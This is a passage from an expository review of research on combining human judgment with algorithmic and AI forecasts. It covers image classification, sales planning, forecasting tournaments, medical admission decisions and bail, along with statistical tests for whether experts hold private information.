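Averaging does not carry over directly to yes-or-no forecasts. If a judge forecasts trouble and the algorithm forecasts none, a rule that gives the algorithm more weight will always produce the algorithm's forecast, so the judge's forecast never changes the result. The judge's forecast can help only if the rule also uses other information, such as how certain each forecast is or which kinds of cases each forecaster tends to get wrong. In the bail example, the point totals showed how certain the algorithm's forecast was.

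Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that uses both kinds of information. The task was to assign each picture one of 16 labels, such as bear, boat or oven. The model assumes that a person and a machine each form a score for every label. It also assumes that the correct label gets a higher score on average, that scores vary from picture to picture, and that the person's scores are correlated with the machine's. The machine outputs all its scores as probabilities. The person reports only one label and a confidence level of low, medium or high, so the model has to infer the person's scores from that answer.

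A computer fits the model to pictures with known labels. It estimates how well people and the machine each separate right labels from wrong ones, how strongly their scores are correlated, and how people use the confidence scale. For a new picture, it calculates the probability of each label given both reports. A person's high-confidence report can outweigh a low-confidence report from the machine, even if the machine is usually more accurate.

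The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs to four degrees, making 4,800 pictures. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people and ran the same pictures through five image-recognition networks, each trained to four levels on distorted images. Some pictures that baffled all six people who saw them were easy for most of the networks, and others were easy for people but hard for most of the networks.

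On the most distorted pictures, combining only the labels chosen by a person and a network gave the right answer 63.6 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.8 percent when the combination also used both confidence reports and a record of which labels each party tended to confuse. The networks' confidence contributed most, probably because they gave a probability for every label while people gave one rating.

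The correlation between a person's scores and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Combining a person with a network therefore added more new information than combining two people or two networks. This could make up for the second forecaster's lower accuracy if the gap wasn't too large. Adding the scores of AlexNet, the weakest network, to a person's sometimes helped less than adding a second person's.

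Steyvers and colleagues call a person and a machine complementary if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This standard is stricter than the usual one, and it suits an organization that could buy a second AI instead of paying a person. Pairs met it only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the machine were about equally accurate.

The paper's formula gives an idea of how narrow this range is. Its prediction uses correlations of 0.33 between a person's scores and a machine's, and 0.71 between two machines' scores. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time gains more from a person than from a second, equally accurate machine only if the person alone is right at least 69 percent of the time. At that limit, either pair would be right about 93 percent of the time. If the person's scores were unrelated to the machine's, the person would need to be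 right only 36 percent of the time.

The person needs much less accuracy to improve on the machine alone. The condition is similar to Bates and Granger's. The person's ability to separate right labels from wrong ones, divided by the machine's, must exceed their correlation. In this example, the person must be right more than about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. A person just above that limit would add almost nothing. All these figures assume that a computer knows the right weights. They also come from older networks and deliberately distorted photographs, so the correlations may be quite different for current AI systems and professional work.

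### When a person does the combining

Usually a person, rather than a computer, combines the two opinions. She reads the AI's answer and then makes up her own mind. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this process.

In the model, the person and the AI each have several pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each piece has a number, which is positive if the evidence favors yes, negative if it favors no, and farther from zero if the evidence is stronger. The number is the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The best decision comes from adding up these numbers, counting each piece once even if both the person and the AI have it. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

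Suppose a doctor scores evidence for a disease as positive and evidence against it as negative. A scan scores −2 and a conversation with the patient scores +3, so her total is +1 and she diagnoses the disease. An AI that has seen only the scan reports −2. This report gives her no new information, so she should keep her diagnosis. If she adds it to her total, she counts the scan twice, gets −1 and changes her mind. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

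Kong and colleagues describe the person with two numbers. Awareness measures how well she allows for the overlap, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she allows for it fully). Trust is a multiplier on the AI's evidence, where 1 means giving it the weight it deserves given the overlap she perceives, and a lower number means discounting it. With awareness and trust both at 1, the pair is never less accurate than either member alone. Outside that ideal, there are three regions:

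- complementarity, where the pair is most accurate
- impairment, where the person would be most accurate without the AI
- automation, where the AI would be most accurate without the person

The boundaries take a simple form for someone who ignores the overlap entirely but has trust of 1. Let λ be the overlap and *k* the AI's capability divided by the person's, where capability measures the strength of all the evidence that each has. The AI impairs the person if *k* is below 2λ − 1. The AI alone is better than the pair if *k* is above

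(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

As the overlap grows, the first boundary rises and the second falls, so the region of complementarity shrinks from both sides. At complete overlap, the only case left is a tie, where the two forecasters are equally accurate.

The next table applies the model to a person who is right 76.0 percent of the time on her own and already has 90 percent of the AI's evidence.

| AI alone | Person with AI | Region |
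|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | impairment |
| 65.1% | 75.1% | impairment |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | boundary between impairment and complementarity |
| 76.0% | 76.6% | complementarity |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | automation |

From the first row to the second, the pair becomes less accurate even though the AI improves. The better AI has more evidence, but nine-tenths of it repeats what the person already knows. When she adds it all to her own total, she gives the shared evidence even more weight relative to the facts that only she has. The tenth that is new to her doesn't make up for this until the AI is about as accurate as she is. With only 10 percent overlap, the same person and an AI that is also right 76.0 percent of the time would together be right 83.0 percent of the time.

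The paradox occurs in the model, but the loss in this example is less than one percentage point. With trust at 1, it can occur only if the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If she gives the AI half the weight, the overlap must exceed 75 percent. Distrust therefore protects someone who double-counts evidence from a weak AI. When the AI is strong, however, distrust makes her use too little of its new evidence, so the AI alone becomes more accurate than the pair sooner.

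### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap using data from ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker worked with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates come from 2,199 answers by 315 of the workers, who first answered alone, then saw the AI's response and answered again.

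Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2 percent alone to 82.4 percent with AI. But workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-4o alone, which puts them in the automation region. They were right in 51 cases that the model got wrong, but wrong in 89 that it got right. Workers with Llama were right 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for Llama alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

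The estimate of trust was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. The researchers then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92 percent of disagreements, while the workers had chosen it in 70 percent. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7 percent, slightly below GPT-4o alone.

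With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. Their better performance suggests that some of their departures from the AI were based on real information.

The figure of a quarter may overstate how much workers distrusted the AI. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got a question right in up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response. Some of the apparent distrust may reflect workers' inability to tell which questions the AI usually got right. The estimate also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers treat questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, though every version is far below 1.

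ChatBench offers much weaker evidence on double-counting. The preferred estimates of overlap were 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but estimates of their awareness were 0.315 with one method and 1 with another. Neither AI made the workers less accurate on average, so the impairment region remains a prediction of the model.

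Professionals may be more prone to giving algorithms too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists underweighted AI predictions and also treated them as independent of their own information. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Both mistakes were in how the radiologists combined the evidence, so a rule with better weights might still have gained accuracy from their own readings.

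## Do human adjustments still improve machine forecasts?

Sales forecasting is a good test of whether people's forecasts add accuracy in practice, because companies make thousands of forecasts and soon learn what they sold. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings, and in all five the combination did better than either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a gain of 16 percent. The gain persisted on cases that were not used to fit the formula.

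Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager". The combination could beat either one alone only because managers and models made partly different errors. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) reports that economists' manual adjustments to their models also made macroeconomic forecasts more accurate more often than not, though with significant exceptions. Both results are decades old, and managers can improve a simple model more than a good one.

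### How planners change sales forecasts

In most supply-chain companies, software produces a first forecast from past sales, and planners then change it by hand rather than averaging it with a forecast of their own. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts from four companies, along with the software's original forecasts and the actual sales. Three of the companies, which made medicines, food and household products, forecast monthly and changed between 61 and 92 percent of the software's forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly and changed 8 percent in one product group and 14 percent in another. Staff from sales, marketing and production usually agreed on the changes in a meeting, where they could use promotional plans, weather forecasts and news from customers.

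The next table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases. The last column shows the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

| Planners' change | Software's forecast | After the change | Repeating last sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |
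| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |

Planners improved the forecasts they lowered but made the ones they raised less accurate. At the manufacturers, the harm came from a minority of forecasts that were raised far too much, and the median error of the raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 percent. At the retailer, even the median error of the raised forecasts doubled.

The retailer's software was also poor. Repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners, so when the planners lowered a forecast, they may only have been correcting an error that better software would not have made. The evidence from the manufacturers is stronger, because the forecasts their planners lowered were also much more accurate than repeating last month's sales.

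A change in the wrong direction always makes a forecast worse, and a change in the right direction improves it only if the change is less than twice the size needed. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 160 because of a promotion, and the company sells 120. She was right that the promotion would increase sales, but she doubled the error from 20 to 40. Averaging her forecast with the software's gives 130, an error of only 10. Averaging halves every change, so it can help when a planner overreacts to real news, but a change in the wrong direction still leaves the forecast worse than the software's.

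Planners often adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction, especially when they made small upward changes. Fildes and colleagues divided the changes into small and large at the median size. Only 36 percent of the retailer's small upward changes were in the right direction, and the rest made the forecast worse. By comparison, 61 percent of its large upward changes, 77 percent of its small downward changes and 82 percent of its large downward changes were in the right direction. The manufacturers' large changes were also in the right direction more often than their small ones. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make a large change only when they trust their information, and hedge with a small one when they don't.

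The researchers attribute the difference between raising and lowering forecasts to optimism. People planning a promotion tend to overestimate its effect. At the retailer, 83 percent of the raised forecasts exceeded actual sales. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), also reports that upward adjustments went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones and were much less likely to help.

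### A randomized test with 1,888 products

The software in these four companies used simple methods, and planners chose which forecasts to change. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) tested human changes to a machine-learning system and randomly assigned products to different amounts of human involvement. A multinational maker of consumer goods used the system to forecast demand from a large online retailer in China. The system's inputs included past demand, signals from the retailer and scheduled promotions.

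The system worked in six steps. For 873 products, it ran without human changes. For 746 products, forecasters could make changes at the two main steps, and for 269, at all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience and specialized in particular types of product. They could learn about a new marketing plan or a change in production by talking to colleagues in other departments. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand. "New" products had been on the market for less than six months.

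| Product and horizon | No human changes | Changes at two steps | Changes at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |

Full human involvement halved the error for established products 13 weeks ahead, but it more than doubled both errors for new products. For established products two weeks ahead, limited involvement worked best. (For new products, the differences between limited involvement and none were small enough to be due to chance.)

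People help more with established products than with new ones, even though the algorithm has the least data on new products. Revilla and colleagues argue that this is because people need past data too. With only a few weeks of sales, they mistake random movements for trends, while the algorithm can draw on data from related products. With an established product, an experienced forecaster knows the normal pattern and can recognize a real departure from it.

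The errors all come from the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted buying habits, so the effects may not be typical in size. The paper is unclear about whether its 13-week figure is an error or the ratio of forecast to actual demand, where 100 percent would be perfect. Either way, full involvement gave the best 13-week result for established products and the worst for new ones.

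### AI systems against expert forecasters

Sales planners work with figures from their own company. Questions about world events, such as whether a government will fall by June, depend mostly on public information, which AI systems can now search for themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI "bots" compete with its Pros, whom it selects for their excellent records. It combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another. The teams' score on each question is

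100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did.

The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, both clear wins for the Pros. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25. In the latest results, it averaged −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Pros still took the top four individual places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

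The human forecasters in these contests had help. According to *FutureEval spring results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that Pros also use language models.

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were still ahead and projected a tie in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.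 One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the latest AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of near-parity because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

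On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is itself a crowd's forecast. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 30 percent. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, including the superforecaster median. None reliably beat the price, and 442 scored worse than they would have by copying it. A high rank on these questions therefore doesn't show that an AI system can do without the crowd.

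### Does a human crowd still add to an AI forecast?

Even if people and an AI were equally accurate, people could still improve the AI's forecasts if the two made different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested this by combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices in a weighted average. It scored each question using weights fitted to the outcomes of the other questions. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better.

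| Questions | AI system | Market price | Combination | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On heavily traded markets, combining the AI's forecast with the market price was more accurate than using either alone. Adding the price cut the AI's error by 16 percent, and adding the AI's forecast improved on the price even though the AI was less accurate. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI already had the price when it made its forecasts, and adding the price again made them slightly worse. The AI's score without the price was 0.085, so the crowd's judgment had already reduced its error by about 12 percent. AI forecasters have improved a great deal since 2025, and the best weight on the price may now be lower.

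Markets are also an unusually accurate form of human forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of the market price (lower is better). The paper attributes the gap to traders watching and responding to each other, which combines knowledge scattered among many people. The language models each answered once, without seeing the others' forecasts. An earlier study found that such a group could match a panel of volunteers who also answered only once.

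Individuals can add much less. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money, while the fundraising was still under way. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was at most 0.45 for the human evaluators and 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No combination of people and AI beat that model alone. At those accuracies, averaging a human ranking with the model's would beat the model only if the correlation between the two rankings was below about 0.3. Managers and a model reading the same project descriptions are unlikely to disagree that much. Thirty projects is a small sample, but the result is consistent with this calculation.

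A second AI may add less than a person does, as Steyvers and colleagues found with image-recognition networks. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading language models also make highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 contributed more than its share to the best combinations because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest. But variety doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots.

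### Conditions in which people help

People most clearly improve a forecast when they know about a coming event that isn't in the machine's data. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which adjustments tended to help when people had reliable news of an event such as a promotion. Without such news, people often made unnecessary changes. This advantage shrinks as machines get more information. The Chinese retail system's inputs already included scheduled promotions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that an AI agent from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. A planner can still know things that a search won't find, such as a production line failure that a colleague has just reported.

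There is less evidence that humans have an advantage at long horizons. In the retail experiment, people improved 13-week forecasts only for established products. The AI tournaments have hardly tested long horizons, since the spring Metaculus questions all resolved within about five months. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions resolved so far also skew toward the shortest horizons.

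Feedback on past adjustments should also help, but the sales planners made little use of it. After the manufacturers' planners changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 33 percent of their changes in the next period also went the wrong way, about the same as their overall rate of 32 percent. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, more than half of the previous week's error tended to recur. Metaculus scores its forecasters on every question and chooses its Pros by their records, though this may work more by selecting good forecasters than by teaching them.

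Showing people their mistakes may not stop them from repeating them. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Fildes and colleagues describe, participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But a company that records the software's forecast, the planner's change and the actual sales can use those records even if the planner doesn't learn from them. It could accept her downward changes, halve her large upward ones and ignore the small ones, then test this rule on new sales.

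## How can private information be told apart from noise?

A company that keeps its planners' forecasts can easily count how often they beat the software. It is harder to find out whether the planners know anything the software could not have worked out from its own data. They may win without any extra knowledge because the software is poor, or have such knowledge and still lose because they use it badly.

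### Cases that look the same to the algorithm

Alur and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an outcome that is the sum of two numbers, one in the record and one that only the expert can see. Their expert notices only whether each number is positive or negative, and her forecast adds +1 for each positive number and −1 for each negative one. Suppose two patients both have a 10 in the record, with hidden numbers of −4 and +4, so their outcomes are 6 and 14. The algorithm predicts 10 for both and is off by 4 each time. The expert predicts 0 and 2, so she is off by 6 and 12. But she gives the higher forecast to the patient with the higher outcome, and an algorithm limited to the record cannot distinguish the two patients.

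An expert who looked only at the record would predict 1 for both patients, apart from noise. She would lose to the algorithm too, so comparing average accuracy cannot tell the two experts apart. What separates them is whether their forecasts still predict the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm. If a forecast adds nothing to the record, then

P(outcome | record, human forecast) = P(outcome | record)

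Statisticians call this conditional independence. Alur and colleagues test for it by pairing cases with the same recorded data and tossing a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, they swap the two human forecasts but not the outcomes. If the forecasts contain nothing beyond the record, each patient could just as easily have received the other's forecast, so swapping should lower the total error about as often as it raises it. In the example above, the expert's squared errors add up to 36 + 144 = 180, and swapping her forecasts raises the total to 16 + 196 = 212. Her forecasts are far too low in either order, but this doesn't count against her because the test compares them only with the same forecasts swapped.

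The next table applies the test to a doctor's yes-or-no decisions. The two patients in each pair have identical records, and admitting a patient counts as a forecast that he will get worse.

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | admitted, got worse | sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| B | sent home, recovered | admitted, got worse | 0 | 2 |
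| C | admitted, got worse | sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| D | sent home, recovered | admitted, got worse | 0 | 2 |
| E | admitted, recovered | sent home, got worse | 2 | 0 |
| F | admitted, got worse | admitted, recovered | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. Swapping changes the total only in pairs A to E, so only five coin tosses matter, and they have 32 equally likely results. One result gives fewer than three errors, five give exactly three, and 26 give more. Counting ties as half, a doctor without private information would do this well about 11 percent of the time (3.5 in 32), so she may have been lucky. With twice as many pairs in the same proportions, the figure would be about 3 percent. For larger samples, a computer repeats the coin tosses, for example 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones.

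Long records rarely match exactly, but the test also works with near matches, as long as doctors treat nearly identical records in nearly the same way. Including more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the added pairs match less closely.

### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals in one American health system. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score for such patients, runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

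The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
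| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The hospitals should have let the score decide if only accuracy mattered, but the doctors were clearly trying to avoid sending a seriously ill patient home, even if that meant many unnecessary admissions.

The swap test gave strong evidence that the doctors also knew something the score left out. Swapping the decisions would change the number of errors in only 70 of the 1,808 pairs, mainly because the doctors admitted both patients in most pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 66 of the 70 and the wrong one in 4. Some of those pairs were only near matches, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, which were all exact matches, the split was 42 to 2. If each pair were a coin flip, a split that favorable to the doctors would occur less than once in a billion times. The result holds however one weighs a missed bleed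 against a needless admission, since each of these swaps adds or removes one error of each kind.

The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine facts. But part of the result could also come from how the study defined a bad outcome. It counted an urgent procedure during the hospital stay, but it could count a patient who went home only if that patient died or returned to the same health system. Admission may therefore have made a bad outcome more likely to be recorded. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

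### Groups that no model can tell apart

Matching quickly stops working as records get longer. Even with only nine facts per patient, a sample of 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, and most groups had only a handful of members. Chest X-rays can't be matched this way because no two are identical.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah therefore form the groups in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* by a looser standard, algorithmic indistinguishability. The analyst first chooses a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in the class,

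|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

X is the recorded data and Y is the outcome. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Members of a group may have quite different records, as long as the differences don't help any model in the class much in predicting Y.

Suppose that 40 percent of the patients in such a group are ill. The models can do little better than predict 40 percent for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.24. A doctor says "ill" for half of the group, and 60 percent of those patients turn out to be ill, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If the forecast becomes 60 percent when she says "ill" and 20 percent when she doesn't, the error falls to 0.20. The paper proves that using human forecasts in this way reduces the squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between those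 forecasts and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, the same as in the example. If the covariance is zero, her answers get no weight.

The researchers tried this with eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists, who checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models were about equally good. But for 148 patients, almost 30 percent, all eight models answered "yes". Within this group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients without the condition, while missing between 7 and 27 percent of those who had it. Their answers therefore helped to distinguish patients with the condition from those without it, even where the models' answers were all the same.

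This is weaker evidence of private information than the bleeding study, because the radiologists, like the models, saw only the X-rays. Their advantage must have come from reading the same image differently. The study also treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, so habits that radiologists share could have been counted as accuracy.

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model using 33 recorded features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2 percent of the time, while the best set of human guessers was right 67.3 percent of the time. Yet human guesses predicted success within every subset of photographs that decision trees of up to five levels could not separate. The guessers could see the whole photograph, including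 details missing from the 33 features the models used.

A detectable signal may still be too weak to improve predictions much. In a follow-up study of the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues replaced the 669 groups with seven, each made up of patients whom small decision trees could not tell apart. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. Adding those decisions lowered the mean squared error of predictions for 724 new patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.

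The doctors' signal was strongest in one of the seven groups. A rule that used their judgment only in that group, and decided the other 86 percent of cases automatically, would have admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0 percent for the doctors. It would have caught 97.4 percent of the bad outcomes, below the 99 percent expected under guidelines. The researchers compared 2,187 such rules on the same 724 patients, so the results for the best-looking rules probably overstate how well they would perform on new patients.

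### How much the information is worth

Whether information exists and whether it is worth having are separate questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure its worth by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how each answer has related to outcomes in the past. The value that a person adds to an AI is then

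best average payoff using both answers − best average payoff using the AI's answer alone

The paper illustrates the idea with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Being without one in the rain means a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 50, and the other two combinations involve no loss. Suppose an AI forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain. The average loss is 25 with the umbrella and 50 without it, so taking it is better. Now suppose a person also looks at the sky and sees dark clouds on half of these days. It rains on 80 percent of the days with dark clouds and 20 percent of the days without them. If she takes the umbrella only when she sees dark clouds, the average loss falls from 25 to 15, so her observation is worth 10.

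If the clouds only separated days with a 60 percent chance of rain from days with a 40 percent chance, the best choice would be to take the umbrella on all of them. Her observation would not improve her decision, although a swap test with enough days would detect it.

Guo and colleagues used this measure to compare radiologists' written reports with five image-reading models, taking the results of two blood tests as the truth. The reports and each model contained information that the other lacked. Because the truth did not come from other radiologists, this is better evidence that radiologists have information that the models lack than one radiologist's agreement with five others.

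They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their answers contained about 30 percent, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

Two equally accurate forecasters can add very different amounts of information to a person's estimate. Guo and colleagues built two AI systems that both predicted house prices with an average error of about 14 percent. One used two facts that the human participants could not interpret, and it added about twice as much information to their estimates as the other did.

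### Other explanations for a positive result

A person's judgment may be linked to the outcome because it changed the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the swap test on 20 kinds of action by student advisers at Georgia State University. Five kinds predicted students' grades or re-enrollment in ways their records did not explain. For example, students whose advisers raised problems with their progress toward a degree tended to get lower grades. The advisers may have noticed trouble that was missing from the records, or their advice may have lowered the grades.

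Schechtman and colleagues prove that no one can tell which explanation is right from records, actions and outcomes alone, so they turned to the advisers' notes, which described personal circumstances, money problems and career plans. One adviser learned that a medical condition kept a student from walking far, and planned a schedule with classrooms close together. The notes make real expertise plausible, but they do not show how much of the statistical link it explains.

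Private information can also be something missing from the data that could be recorded. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines the reasons judges in Harris County, Texas, wrote for bail decisions that did not fit the recorded data. Some forms contained errors, some defendants had records in other counties, and some details came up only at the hearing. Correcting the forms and linking the counties' databases would give an algorithm the first two kinds of information. Likewise, a hospital that learns why its doctors predict better than the score could start recording whether patients take blood thinners, and the doctors might then have no further information to contribute.

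A positive result therefore applies only to the particular record tested and, when the test uses indistinguishable groups, to a particular class of models. People who add something to the predictions of five-level decision trees may add nothing to those of a large neural network. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares an algorithm that uses the same facts about everyone with a person who chooses which facts to look at in each case. It finds that having more facts generally helps more than being able to choose them, unless one knows precisely how the facts are related.

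A negative result doesn't prove that the judgments are noise either. When a judgment is rare, most pairs contain two identical judgments, so the test has little power. Agreement among experts can't replace a check against outcomes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better in a randomized trial. They agreed with one another fairly often, but they were right 48.5 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases.

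### Recording forecasts that nobody acts on

All these methods need data on outcomes and on human judgments made without the algorithm. If a doctor sees the score first and adopts it, any two patients with the same record get the same forecast, and the swap test finds nothing. She may have known nothing beyond the record, or she may have set aside something important because the score looked authoritative. Recording her forecast before she sees the score makes it possible to distinguish these two explanations.

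Few organizations keep such data, so researchers often have to create them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses judgments by 227 radiologists on 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 under each of the four conditions. Comparing the conditions can show what the history contributes and how the AI changes the radiologists' answers.

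An organization can also collect human forecasts where people should not make the decision. Suppose a hospital lets an algorithm decide whom to admit. For a random sample of patients, a doctor could write down a probability and a one-line reason before the algorithm runs, and the hospital could keep both sealed until it knows the outcome. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because it may differ between two patients the doctor would admit. If nobody acts on the forecast, it cannot have changed the outcome, which removes the ambiguity in the advisers' data. The hospital must be able to observe the outcome whatever the algorithm decides, which bail courts cannot do for defendants they keep in jail.

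If the sealed forecasts predict outcomes among patients with the same record, the doctors' reasons can help the hospital choose which new facts to record. Once the hospital has those facts for the same patients, it can add them to the record and repeat the test on the old forecasts to see whether the doctors knew anything else that the record leaves out.

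## Do bail judges improve on risk scores when they override them?

A bail court finds out whether a defendant would come back only if it releases him. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, releases 70 and jails 30, and seven of the 70 miss a court date. An algorithm that sees only the records would have released all 100, but the court's files don't show how many of them would then have missed a date. If the 30 in jail were like the others, 10 of the 100 would have. But the judge may have jailed the 30 because they seemed likely to run. If 40 percent of them would have done so, the total would have been 19, and she was right to override the algorithm.

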